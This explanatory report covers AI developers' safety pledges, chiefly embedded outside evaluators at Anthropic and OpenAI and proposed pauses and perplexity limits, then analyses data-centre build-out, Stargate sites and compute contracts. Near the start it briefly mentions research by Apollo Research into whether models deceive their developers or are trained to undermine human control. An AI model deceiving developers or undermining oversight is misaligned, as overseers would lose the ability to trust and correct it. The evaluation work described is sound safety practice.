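In his September essay, Amodei also promised that Anthropic would host embedded evaluators, independent experts who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, quickly pledged to do the same, and both companies began to deliver within ten weeks. "Pacing the Frontier", a July letter from AI company employees, had already called for slower development, but unlike the chief executives' pledges, it didn't commit the companies to anything.

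Anthropic started first. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had begun to receive employee-like access. OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Its agreement with Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, is the most useful for comparison:

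| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Office, company hardware and internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk assessors | Models in training, evaluation and internal use, within an agreed scope |
| Main limits | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No internal Slack; substantive conversations with unapproved staff must involve OpenAI |
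| Publication | No veto over findings; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute | After OpenAI redacts confidential information; Apollo may describe the limits on its work |

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report, gives the details of METR's access. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a broader task that includes checking whether training encourages models to undermine human control and whether anyone could detect it.

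Critics say OpenAI has delivered less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She considers these conversations important because employees can point out what outsiders have missed. Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside investigations before the company fired him, called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise". His dismissal gives him a reason to be critical, but he also knew how outsiders had worked with the company.

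OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners and thinks the programme may satisfy the White House accord, which OpenAI cited. He concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's earlier, stronger pledge.

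It is fair to call OpenAI's promise "cut so far", since the company may still widen access. Anthropic has mostly kept its promise through METR, although an evaluator who can't see a model's architecture has less access than many employees. But Mowshowitz thinks neither company has provided the full access it promised.

Competition seems to have both helped and harmed this pledge. Altman matched Anthropic's offer though no law required it, which is consistent with Amodei's "race to the top". But according to Reuters, both companies then sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Delivering on the promise was much harder for OpenAI than publicly matching Anthropic's, because it meant exposing information that rivals would value.

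### The essays of 30 November

Amodei's second essay and a response from OpenAI appeared within hours of each other. Amodei asked Congress for mandatory risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, limits on self-improving AI, and controls on the pace of development. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Developers would raise these limits as safety methods improved.

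Alongside these proposals, Anthropic now voluntarily waits 14 days before using a newly trained, more advanced model in research on future models, with an exception for safety work. Amodei wants the law to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's own wait is less than a quarter of the low end of that range. Gan's model predicts this kind of gap between what a company does alone and what it would accept if everyone had to comply.

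OpenAI's essay doesn't offer a matching delay to pretraining. It supports shared standards so that cautious companies aren't "at a competitive disadvantage", as quoted in Mint's *People must remain in control of future*. But it doesn't specify a role for governments, who would check compliance, or a penalty for developers that cross a limit, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Amodei's plan has clearer enforcement, but it depends on Congress.

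OpenAI did make one concession that could help rivals coordinate. It promised to publish its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, even though competitors could learn from the figures. For a text of *N* words, where the model gave the *i*-th correct word a probability of *p_i*, perplexity is:

exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p_i*)

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gives every correct word a probability of 1/8 has a perplexity of 8, and one that gives it 1/4 has a perplexity of 4. Developers could in principle agree not to go below a certain perplexity without stronger safeguards, which would turn a vague promise to slow down into one they could check.

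Amodei welcomed the measure as a step towards a common standard. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admits that developers calculate perplexity in different ways and that perplexity doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also computes its figures from internal code that outsiders can't inspect, so a rival would have to trust those figures before agreeing to slow down because of them.

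## How much announced data-centre capacity gets built

A developer can delay a model on its own, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026, but it needs landowners, power companies, equipment makers, lenders and local officials to open a data centre on time. Many developers announce a project before they have agreements with any of these parties, so the share of projects that succeed depends heavily on whether projects are counted from their announcement or from a later stage.

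### From announcement to operation

After the announcement, a developer has to secure land, permits and a source of power, usually a grid connection. It also needs finance, and often a tenant, before it can put up the building, install the chips and switch them on. The order varies. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), of SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks data centres, say in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* that getting from buying land to delivering a data centre can take more than four years. They consider a project past its riskiest phase once it has at least two, and preferably all three, of land, power and permits.

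In a hypothetical pipeline that starts with 100 GW of announcements and ends with 20 GW in operation, the completion rate could be almost anything:

| Stage reached | Capacity | Share that eventually operates |
|---|---:|---:|
| Announcement | 100 GW | 20% |
| Land | 60 GW | 33% |
| Permits | 40 GW | 50% |
| Grid connection agreed | 30 GW | 67% |
| Finance | 25 GW | 80% |
| Construction | 22 GW | 91% |

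Announced projects are also taking longer to start. Those that broke ground in the year to the third quarter of 2026 did so just over two years after they were announced, up from about 18 months for those that started between 2020 and mid-2025, according to GlobalData figures in IT-Online's *ESG, infrastructure constraints put AI progress at risk* (2026). Epoch AI found that the largest AI sites then need between 1 and 3.6 years of construction to reach 1 GW.

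In a boom, these delays make developers seem to complete a smaller share of their announced projects than they do. If every project takes three years to open and announcements double each year, this year's openings come from announcements made three years ago, which were one eighth the size of this year's. Dividing this year's openings by this year's announcements would then give a completion rate of 12.5%, even if developers finished everything they announced.

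### Was half of 2026's capacity cancelled?

The most widely repeated estimate is that 30–50% of the data-centre capacity due to open in 2026 will probably be late. It comes from *Data center outlook* (February 2026) by Olivia Wang, an analyst at the market-research company Sightline Climate, now called Currence. Wang counted 777 large data centres, with 190 GW of capacity, that developers had announced since 2024. About 140 of them, with at least 16 GW, were due to open in 2026. Only about 5 GW of that capacity was under construction, and 11 GW showed no visible progress, although a typical build takes 12 to 18 months. Her estimate was a judgment based on the previous year, when 26% of the expected capacity was delayed.

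Latitude Media correctly reported the 16 GW as a worldwide total, but TechSpot and others presented it as a US figure. According to Semafor, Bloomberg wrote in April that nearly half of the year's US projects would be "delayed or canceled". Tom's Hardware then presented that forecast as something that had already happened, in an article headlined *Half of planned US data center builds have been delayed or canceled*. In July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) repeated the February numbers under the company's new name.

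Sightline had recorded only nine cancellations, about 1% of its 777 projects, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). That figure contradicts the claim that half were cancelled. The real number is probably higher, because a delay is often the clearest public sign that a project is dead, as Wang told Hiar (2026) in *Data center construction delays grow*. In June, Sightline's founders, Zou and Taylor, predicted in *The IPO boom is back, baby!* that roughly half of announced US capacity would never get built, but that forecast covers the whole US pipeline, including projects due years from now.

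Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis also reject the 30–50% estimate, arguing that Sightline's sample omits many ordinary projects and over-represents huge announcements by inexperienced developers. One such developer announced a 5 GW campus called Data City, with 300 MW due in 2026, but satellite images show no physical progress. SemiAnalysis says the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 GW under construction. Over six months, its forecast of North American capacity at the end of 2026 changed by about 1% for sites that large cloud companies build themselves and by less than 5% for space that developers rent out.

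They are probably right that Sightline counted too little construction. If 30–50% of the 16 GW was going to be late, 8–11 GW would open on time. At least 3 GW of that would have had to start and finish in about ten months, since only 5 GW was under construction in February. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed*, which draws on satellite images of US sites, puts capacity under construction in November 2026 at 58 GW. That is twice the level of a year earlier, so about 29 GW was under way in late 2025. Some of that wasn't due until 2027 or later, but at normal building speeds much more than 5 GW should have been due in 2026.

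SemiAnalysis's stable forecast is weaker evidence. The firm had already moved speculative projects to 2028 or later, so its forecast would hardly change when they missed their 2026 dates. The stability shows that SemiAnalysis never believed those dates, not that developers met them. The firm also sells a rival tracker, and outsiders can't check most of its data.

In a separate satellite analysis, SynMax estimated that about 40% of US projects due in 2026 were at risk of running more than three months late (Tom's Hardware, *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*). The companies denied this. The claim that half of 2026's capacity was cancelled is false. The estimate that 30–50% would be late is plausible for the large projects Sightline followed, but probably too high for the whole industry, because delays are worst among smaller and newer developers.

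### Why the other estimates differ

GlobalData found that 526 of 583 projects announced in 2025, or 90%, hadn't reached construction by June 2026. This is less alarming than it sounds beside Sightline's finding, because the projects were only 5 to 17 months old. Even before waits lengthened, projects took about 18 months on average to break ground, so roughly 90% would be expected even if developers eventually built everything. GlobalData's ratings are more informative. MEED reports that GlobalData gave only 31 of the 526 a high likelihood of reaching construction, 387 a medium one and 108 a low one. Another 149 projects from 2023 hadn't started either, and normal lead times are a less plausible explanation for those.

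The investment research firm Bernstein estimated in October that about 35% of the US pipeline is credible, according to Hindustan Times' *America's $10 trillion AI data centre boom faces delays, rising costs*. The fullest account is a Chinese article, 观察者网's *美国近70%的数据中心计划是造假？* (2026), which covers Bernstein's analysis of 8,858 North American projects. Bernstein started with 586 GW and removed capacity based on early stage of development, weak tenants, the developer's record and the risk of state regulation.

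586 − 198 − 113 − 48 − 28 = 199 GW, or 34%

About half of the capacity Bernstein removed was simply at too early a stage, though the article's title raises the possibility that nearly 70% of US plans are fake. About 497 GW of the total had only been announced, and Bernstein expected roughly a quarter of that to go ahead. The 199 GW it considered credible also includes 75 GW already under construction, which is about 84% of the remaining 89 GW.

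Even the 199 GW isn't certain to be built, because none of Bernstein's four filters directly tests whether a developer has a power supply or financing. Bernstein also expects the 199 GW to take five to ten years to build.

*Data center hate is snowballing* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, counted at least 75 US projects, worth more than $130 billion, that developers delayed or cancelled in the first quarter of 2026. This count doesn't measure what share of announced projects gets built. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that a 1 GW campus costs about $41 billion, a third of it for buildings and power. At that cost, the 75 projects would total about 3 GW if their stated values include computing equipment, and 9 or 10 GW if they don't. Either total is small compared with Bernstein's pipeline.

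Goldman Sachs estimated that only 50% of planned capacity might open "in the near term", according to The Week's *Data centers*, which doesn't define the period.

| Tracker | What it counted | Result | Question it answers |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Sightline | 16 GW due worldwide in 2026 | 30–50% late | Will it open on time? |
| GlobalData | 583 projects announced in 2025 | 90% not started | Has construction begun? |
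| Data Center Watch | US projects with setbacks | 75 in one quarter | How many ran into trouble? |
| Bernstein | 586 GW in North America | 34% credible | Is it likely to get built at all? |
| Goldman Sachs | Planned capacity | 50% | How much will open soon? |

Averaging these percentages would be meaningless because they measure different things in different groups of projects. The same data centre can be credible, late and not yet started. A completion rate also depends on whether it is measured in projects or capacity. If developers finished nine 100 MW projects and abandoned one 5 GW project, they would have completed 90% of their projects but only 15% of their planned capacity.

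### Shocks and foreseeable delays

Trackers list many causes of delay but seldom match a cause to each project, so nobody can say how much of the shortfall each cause explains. It is easier to judge which causes developers could have foreseen when they made their promises, mostly in 2024 and 2025.

Developers could have foreseen grid delays. New grid infrastructure takes 5 to 15 years to build, while a data centre takes one to three, and developers in Europe's main hubs can wait seven to ten years for a connection, according to IT-Online. Transformers, which change the supply's voltage, were also scarce well before the promises of 2025. Delivery took 24 to 30 months before 2020 and can now take up to five years, according to Sightline data in The Standard's *US AI expansion hit by power shortages*. Even the pre-2020 wait was longer than the 18 months in which developers hoped to build.

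Many developers planned their own gas plants to avoid waiting for the grid. By mid-2026 they had proposed 189 GW of them in the US, roughly double the total six months earlier, according to Axios' *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *US data centers could wipe out 15 years' worth of progress* reports that turbine prices have risen by 50% and that one manufacturer is now offering production slots for 2032. A developer that chose gas in early 2025 knew its own needs but may not have expected so many rivals to order turbines too. Cleanview had identified about 90 GW of on-site generation, of which only 2.2% was operating and 1.2% was under construction.

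Shortages of memory and chips appear much less often as a reason for unfinished buildings. Some commentators worry about the reverse, that AI companies will have bought more chips than their data centres can hold. Changes to chip systems can still cause delays. When Nvidia redesigned its GB200 system, the data-centre company Core Scientific had to redesign its infrastructure in Texas. Satellite counts may understate chip shortages because they would miss one inside a finished building.

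The credit problem was closer to a sudden shock. The price of debt linked to several AI infrastructure companies fell sharply in one week in October 2026, and CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, lost almost a quarter of its market value, according to Hindustan Times. Its competitor Nebius had raised only about 20% of the $250 billion it needed for 5 GW. Developers couldn't have predicted when lenders would become nervous, but they knew their plans depended on borrowing. Some customers can also cancel their contracts if a site opens late, so after a short delay a developer may lose its customer and then its loans.

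The rapid growth of opposition was more surprising than slow permits, which planners could have expected. Data Center Watch counted 396 active opposition groups at the end of 2025 and 833 three months later. In June, SemiAnalysis dismissed most bans because they covered places with few serious projects. Maine, whose governor vetoed a statewide ban, had less than 5 MW planned. That argument has looked weaker since the November elections. Nine states now have a governor or governor-elect who has imposed or promised a pause, and those states hold 41% of planned US capacity, according to Cleanview. Most of the pauses would affect projects that haven't started. Bernstein removed only 5% of its pipeline to account for state regulation, perhaps because it had already excluded many of the same projects for other reasons.

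### Record construction alongside missed promises

The industry still grew. Van Nieuwerburgh writes that the combined capital spending of Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet passed $400 billion in 2025 and was on course to exceed $800 billion in 2026, which would be more than the cash their businesses generate. Part of the increase reflects higher prices, and much of the money goes to chips. But spending on US data-centre construction also more than doubled in two years, to $85 billion a year, according to census data in Henderson's *Data centers are now the largest financial bet in US history*.

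Physical counts confirm that capacity is growing. Sightline counted nearly 6 GW opened worldwide in 2025, a record, and expected more in 2026. Even if half of the 16 GW due in 2026 were late, the other 8 GW would exceed the 2025 total by a third. In the US, Cleanview counted 65 GW operating by November 2026. Developers started another 8.4 GW in the third quarter, 28% less than in the second but 55% more than a year earlier, and October was the second-biggest month on record.

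Bernstein's estimates show that data-centre capacity can grow fast even if most of what is announced doesn't get built. The credible share of the pipeline barely moved, from 33% in July to 35% in August and 34% in October, but the pipeline itself grew from 411 to 586 GW. Credible capacity therefore rose from about 136 to 199 GW, an increase of nearly half. Some of that increase may come from better coverage of projects.

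An announcement costs little and may help a developer secure lenders, tenants or a place in the queue for power before a rival does. According to Latitude Media, developers often announce several projects at once to see which can get permits and power fastest. This makes sense for each developer, but it means that many announced projects will fail.

Competition also gives developers a reason to finish the projects that go ahead quickly. They order equipment before they need it, install their own generators and use prefabricated parts. Build times for projects that break ground have fallen by five months, according to SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026). In New Jersey, the developer DataOne planned to deliver its first 50 MW to Nebius in four months. It took 10 or 11 months, which Knuhtsen and colleagues still call very fast by industry standards.

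Faster construction may not have shortened the total time from announcement to opening, because projects now wait longer before construction starts. The average wait in GlobalData's sample rose by at least six months, slightly more than the five months that SynMax says builders have saved. The two samples differ, so the comparison is rough.

Faster building does not help every developer. Buyers now secure scarce equipment by paying in advance, commonly 10–15% for on-site power systems, which favours companies with more cash. A large developer that gets the equipment to open its data centre on time may therefore delay a smaller one. In that case, competition affects which developers miss their commitments more than how much capacity the industry opens.

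### One customer, several requests

A customer that needs one data centre may apply for power in several places and build wherever it gets a connection first. If customers make *k* requests for each data centre they want, and eventually build a share *r* of those data centres, the apparent completion rate is:

*r* / *k*

If *r* is 80% and *k* is 4, only 20% of requests lead to a data centre, even though customers get 80% of what they wanted. Bernstein's 34% could mean that customers will build about two thirds of what they want and have listed each site twice. Nobody has published data showing how many of the projects behind Bernstein's figure are duplicates.

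By April 2026, Texas's grid operator was assessing connection requests for more than 410 GW, over 87% of it for data centres, on a grid whose record demand is about 85 GW. SemiAnalysis classes 311 GW of these requests as "phantom" demand, which includes speculative projects and duplicates. Speculative requests began to slow after the state required applicants to show that they controlled a site and to pay at least $100,000 for a study. Nationally, McKinsey's *Powering AI* found that requests were nine times the new demand it projects for 2030. Even projects with contracts or a high chance of starting within a year came to twice that demand.

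Duplicates matter less for a promise about total capacity. If a frontier developer promised 10 GW, considered twenty sites of 2 GW each and opened five of them on time, it would have kept its promise, even though a tracker of individual sites would record fifteen failures.

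## What happened to individual compute projects

In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan. They promised a total capacity, so losing a few sites wouldn't break the promise. By July 2026, the partners had announced campuses in Wisconsin, Ohio, New Mexico and other states, and projects in the United Arab Emirates and South Korea, according to ServerNews' *Stargate* (2026). Projects in Britain and Norway had run into trouble.

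### What Stargate had delivered

Two of the eight buildings at Stargate's first campus, in Abilene, Texas, opened in September 2025. Crusoe is building the campus, and Oracle runs it for OpenAI. LeMagIT's *IA américaine* puts the two buildings at 200 MW and reports that Oracle had planned to occupy them anyway, so this capacity might have been built without Stargate. The other six were due by mid-2026, but construction was continuing in early July, so the last of them may have been slightly late.

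| Project | Capacity promised | Capacity delivered | Cost announced or reported | Money known so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate as a whole | 10 GW by 2029 | About 200 MW by March 2026 | $500bn over four years | No clear total |
| Abilene | 1.2 GW by mid-2026 | The same 200 MW by March 2026 | – | – |
| New Mexico (Project Jupiter) | 2.45 GW in 2028 | None yet | Up to $165bn | $18bn in loans by September 2026 |
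| Ohio | About 8 GW by 2032, the first 0.8 GW in 2028 | None yet | – | $1.5bn from Nvidia in August 2026 |
| Loughton, England (Microsoft and Nscale) | 50 MW by the end of 2026, later 2027 | None | About £2bn | – |

The 200 MW is 2% of Stargate's target, which is weak evidence of failure after 14 months because large sites take years to build. It is too early to judge the promise as a whole.

Spending is harder to trace to individual projects. Oracle spent $28.5 billion on capital investment in the three months to August 2026, up from $8.5 billion a year earlier (Wheatley, 2026, *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center*). But that total covers all of Oracle's data centres, including those for other customers.

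### The expansion at Abilene

Since mid-2025, OpenAI and Oracle had discussed enlarging Abilene from 1.2 GW to about 2 GW. In March 2026, Bloomberg reported that they had dropped the plan. Most reports put the lost expansion at 600 MW, although the two totals differ by about 800 MW. Oracle called the coverage "false and incorrect".

Oracle and Bloomberg were mostly talking about different things. Oracle defended the progress of the existing campus, while Bloomberg had described an expansion lease that nobody had signed, as Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* (2026) explains. One of the Bloomberg reporters then clarified that a separate agreement for Oracle to supply OpenAI with 4.5 GW remained on track, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports* (2026). LeMagIT, however, reported that OpenAI and Oracle were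 giving up the whole site, which Oracle's statement contradicts.

Several problems contributed to Oracle and OpenAI's decision not to expand their flagship Stargate data center in Texas. Talks dragged on because of financing and because OpenAI kept changing its demand forecasts, according to ServerNews' *Oracle и OpenAI передумали расширять флагманский ИИ ЦОД Stargate в Техасе*. Winter weather had also disrupted the liquid cooling in several buildings, shutting them down for days. The Information reported that power for the expansion was about a year away, by which time Nvidia would be selling its next-generation Vera Rubin chips. OpenAI would have been paying for a site designed around the older Blackwell chips.

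Sachin Katti, who was responsible for expanding OpenAI's compute, said the company "chose to put that additional capacity in other locations", as quoted in TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center*. His claim is hard to check because OpenAI was already developing more than half a dozen other sites and could point to any of them as the new location.

OpenAI's plan moved elsewhere, and other companies soon wanted the space. Nvidia reportedly paid Crusoe a $150 million deposit to keep chips made by its rival AMD out of the expansion, and discussed a lease with Meta. By July, Microsoft, which competes with OpenAI, had arranged with Crusoe to use additional facilities at Abilene.

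Financing and OpenAI's shifting forecasts explain more than a power shortage does. A shortage can't be the whole explanation, because Meta and Microsoft would have faced the same wait. Oracle reportedly carried more than $100 billion of debt for its Stargate commitments, while Meta planned to invest up to $135 billion that year. Competition probably affected who got the space more than whether anyone would use it.

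### Britain, Norway and the move to leasing

OpenAI launched Stargate UK in September 2025 with Nvidia and Nscale, a British data-centre company. In April 2026 it reportedly paused the project, citing high energy costs and regulatory uncertainty, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Reportedly Pulls the Plug on UK Supercomputer Unveiled During Trump's Visit* (2026). OpenAI never took the Nvidia chips it had arranged for the site, but it hasn't ruled out resuming the project.

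"Delayed" is the best description so far. Energy costs and regulation rarely change completely in seven months, so OpenAI could probably have foreseen much of the difficulty. The same conditions didn't deter Google, which later agreed to take capacity at a separate Nscale site in west London. ServerNews gives no reason for the trouble in Norway, so it is unclear whether OpenAI lost that capacity or only postponed it.

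OpenAI was also changing how it obtained compute. LeMagIT describes Stargate as OpenAI's attempt to build its own data centres and depend less on Microsoft. Compute Forecast, a small trade site, reports in *OpenAI's Chris Malone Departs as Data Center Strategy Shifts* (2026) that OpenAI now relies more on Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, and that its head of data centres left in August 2026. The signed deals support this account. In New Mexico, Oracle is the tenant and will own the chips that OpenAI uses, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*. In Ohio, SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy will own the buildings and lease them to OpenAI.

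Leasing lets OpenAI add capacity without borrowing to build it, but OpenAI then depends on its suppliers and their lenders to open sites on time. Leasing also makes Stargate a poor measure of OpenAI's total compute. LeMagIT puts the servers running OpenAI's services at 1.9 GW by the end of 2025, more than nine times the 200 MW at Abilene.

### OpenAI's spending totals

OpenAI originally planned to spend about $1.4 trillion on compute. By early 2026, the figure had fallen to about $600 billion. Compute Forecast describes both as spending through 2030, which would make the cut 57%. But ServerNews gives 2033 as the end date for the $1.4 trillion and 2030 for the $600 billion. If ServerNews is right, the 57% compares a plan of about eight years, counting from 2026, with one of five.

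How much of the older plan fell before 2031 depends on how quickly OpenAI expected its annual spending to grow. If the first year's spending is 1 and it grows at a rate *g*, the share due in the first five of eight years is:

((1 + *g*)^5 − 1) / ((1 + *g*)^8 − 1)

| Assumed annual growth in spending | Part of the $1.4tn due by 2030 | Change to $600bn |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% (an even split) | $875bn | −31% |
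| 10% | $747bn | −20% |
| 25% | $579bn | +4% |
| 50% | $375bn | +60% |

The fall to $600 billion reflects a cut in OpenAI's plans for the years to 2030 only if the company had expected its compute spending to grow by less than about 23% a year. It expected revenue to grow about twentyfold by 2030, so it is quite plausible that it expected compute spending to grow faster than 23% a year. The lower figure may therefore reflect a cut, a shorter forecast period or some of both.

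Compute Forecast reports that the total later rose to about $750 billion. It gives the new total the same 2030 end date as the $600 billion, which makes the 25% rise easier to accept, but the rise has only one weak source.

Some other totals measure different things. In June 2026, *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks* (Chang, 2026) used a figure of US$665 billion, which, judging by the title, may add up deals with suppliers. In August, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expected OpenAI to spend about $600 billion on Nvidia chips alone through 2030, according to CNA's *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee*. If that is right, either OpenAI's total has grown or the earlier $600 billion left something out. None of these amounts can be converted directly into gigawatts, because chip prices and performance change every year.

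### What each kind of contract binds

News reports often describe very different agreements as "deals". How binding a compute promise is depends on who can withdraw and what they would lose by doing so.

| Agreement | Example | Who may withdraw | Cost of withdrawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter of intent | OpenAI and Nvidia, at least 10 GW of systems (September 2025) | Usually either side | Usually little beyond reputation and preparation |
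| Lease | OpenAI and SB Energy in Ohio, 20 years (August 2026) | The tenant, as the lease allows | Usually unpaid rent or compensation |
| Guarantee | Nvidia's support for the Ohio leases (August 2026) | Usually nobody alone once it takes effect, unless a stated exit applies | Up to $105bn for Nvidia if OpenAI defaults |
| Purchase contract | Anthropic's contracts for chips and computing capacity | The buyer, only where the contract allows | Often the full price, used or not |

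No lease was signed for the Abilene expansion, so OpenAI could withdraw at little cost. Anthropic has much less freedom to back out of its compute commitments. Reuters reported that the company expected to spend at least $518 billion on compute over a decade, about 80% of it non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026).

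0.8 × $518 billion ≈ $414 billion

The New York Times counted agreements worth up to $807 billion, but The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) notes that the final cost of some of them depends on conditions such as how much capacity suppliers deliver. The two estimates use different documents and definitions, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much Anthropic could cancel.

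Firm purchase contracts make a developer more likely to get its compute, but they can also make a safety pause more expensive. Anthropic's five largest deals would cost about $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver everything, more than twice its annualized revenue in mid-2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). If Anthropic paused training, it would still have to pay for the chips. It could use some of them to serve customers, since it says demand exceeds its supply, but that would help less if demand weakened.

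These contracts don't necessarily protect other electricity customers, who could have to pay for power lines that a cancelled data centre no longer needs. On 5 November 2026, OpenAI pledged "financial assurances" against cancellations and delays (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*). Two days earlier, the Democrats had won both houses of Congress after campaigning for curbs on data-centre construction. Political pressure is therefore a more likely reason for the pledge than competition, although Google and Anthropic had made similar promises about electricity costs.

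### Nvidia's guarantee for Ohio

The Ohio campus needs a guarantee because its main parties are weak borrowers for a project of this size. According to *Who Pays First* (Perera, 2026), a reading of the companies' filings, SB Energy's data-centre business hasn't yet earned any revenue and OpenAI lacks an investment-grade credit rating. Lenders might doubt that OpenAI could pay rent for 20 years. Nvidia, which has much more money and wants to sell the chips, reduces that doubt by guaranteeing part of the buildings' value.

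The money and obligations move in this order:

1. SB Energy raises money from lenders and investors, including Nvidia, and builds the campus.
2. OpenAI starts to pay rent only as SB Energy completes capacity and makes it available. OpenAI (2026) expects the first 800 MW in 2028.
3. If OpenAI defaults, SB Energy looks for another tenant or sells the building.
4. If SB Energy recovers less than a guaranteed minimum, Nvidia generally pays the difference.
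5. OpenAI owes Nvidia whatever Nvidia paid.

If Nvidia guaranteed a minimum of $12 billion for one building, OpenAI became insolvent, and SB Energy could sell the building for only $8 billion, Nvidia would pay the $4 billion difference. It could then claim that amount from OpenAI, but might recover very little because of the insolvency. Nvidia also has other options, such as taking over the lease, according to Avcioglu (2026) in *Nvidia to invest $1.5B, provide up to $105B guarantee*.

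Under the agreement, Nvidia backs the value of the buildings and doesn't promise to pay OpenAI's rent every month (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*), so CNA's description of it as a guarantee of lease payments is misleading. The $105 billion is a maximum, so it shouldn't be added to the money that companies have invested in the site. By 17 November, Nvidia had made no payments under any of its guarantees.

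Nvidia's guarantee for OpenAI's data centre campus was much smaller than originally proposed. In July 2026, Nvidia was discussing a guarantee of about $250 billion for the whole campus and another $350 billion in financing for chips (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia in talks to guarantee $250bn of OpenAI data centre debt*). Its shares fell 5% after the first reports. In August, Nvidia planned to reduce its initial commitment to less than $120 billion for a first phase of about 5 GW (Patrizio, 2026, *Nvidia scales back financing guarantee for OpenAI data center*). The agreement signed on 17 August capped the guarantee at $105 billion.

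The capacity figures look inconsistent because some count all the power a site needs and others count only its computing equipment. The 10 GW campus will have about 8 GW of computing equipment, and the first phase of about 5 GW will have 4.25 GW. On the second measure, the guarantee changed as follows:

$250 billion / 8 GW ≈ $31 billion per GW

$105 billion / 4.25 GW ≈ $25 billion per GW

Nvidia halved the capacity it covered and reduced its maximum exposure per gigawatt by about a fifth. But it had never publicly promised $250 billion, so it didn't break a commitment. OpenAI still leased the whole campus, and Nvidia can choose to extend its support to the second half. No capacity has been lost so far, although the second half may be harder to finance.

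Investors' concerns are the clearest explanation for the smaller guarantee. The companies reworked it to address worries about Nvidia's risk, according to *OpenAI Locks In Lease for Huge Data Center in Ohio*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times. Competition helps explain why Nvidia offered a guarantee at all. In return, Nvidia became the exclusive chip supplier for the first half of the site, where each generation of chips could bring it $150–200 billion in revenue, according to DataCenterNews US. Google has also used its finances to help AI companies sign leases.

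But the guarantee covers each building only once it is complete and ready for service, so it doesn't protect lenders if SB Energy never finishes one. OpenAI acknowledges that the project still depends on permits, environmental reviews, infrastructure and financing. The campus also needs a new 9.2 GW gas plant, so the guarantee may make the site easier to finance without making its power supply more certain.

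### Project Jupiter's delayed pipeline

The power supply for Project Jupiter, a Stargate campus in New Mexico, fell behind the project's signed lease. Oracle will be the main tenant, and a subsidiary of the investment firm Blue Owl Capital is building the campus. The developers switched from a planned gas plant to 2.45 GW of fuel cells, which use less water but still need natural gas.

That gas is supposed to arrive through a 17-mile pipeline. Its completion date moved from August 2026 to February 2027 after New Mexico's State Land Office refused permits, according to TradingPedia's *Oracle Moves to Limit Risk on Flagship AI Data Center* (2026). The Week reports that regulators "blocked" the pipeline, but the new date suggests the builders still expect to complete it. An air-quality permit is also uncertain. New Mexico's Supreme Court rejected challenges to the permitting process in September,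 but the hearing officer had stepped aside and needed to be replaced, according to Asianet Newsable's *ORCL Stock Slides To Early August Levels*.

In September, Oracle sent the developer a force majeure notice. A force majeure clause excuses a party from some obligations when events outside its control prevent it from meeting them. Oracle wants to delay certain payments if the campus misses its planned 2028 opening, but isn't trying to end its lease. The contract's wording determines whether a refused permit qualifies as force majeure.

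The notice would shift part of the cost of a delay from Oracle to the developer, which had already drawn $18 billion in loans, according to ABC Money's *Oracle force majeure notice rattles $165bn data centre plan* (2026). Even at 5.11%, the US government's own borrowing rate at the time, six months' interest would cost:

$18 billion × 5.11% × 0.5 ≈ $460 million

The developer probably pays a higher rate. If rent also starts later, it will have to cover those payments from another source. Oracle could suffer too, because it can't collect revenue from capacity that isn't running, and it already spends more cash than it generates.

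The pipeline is delayed, but it is too early to call the campus late. Oracle says the campus "remains on our planned schedule", and a pipeline finished in February 2027 would still be ready before the 2028 opening date. No capacity has been lost, moved or taken by a rival.

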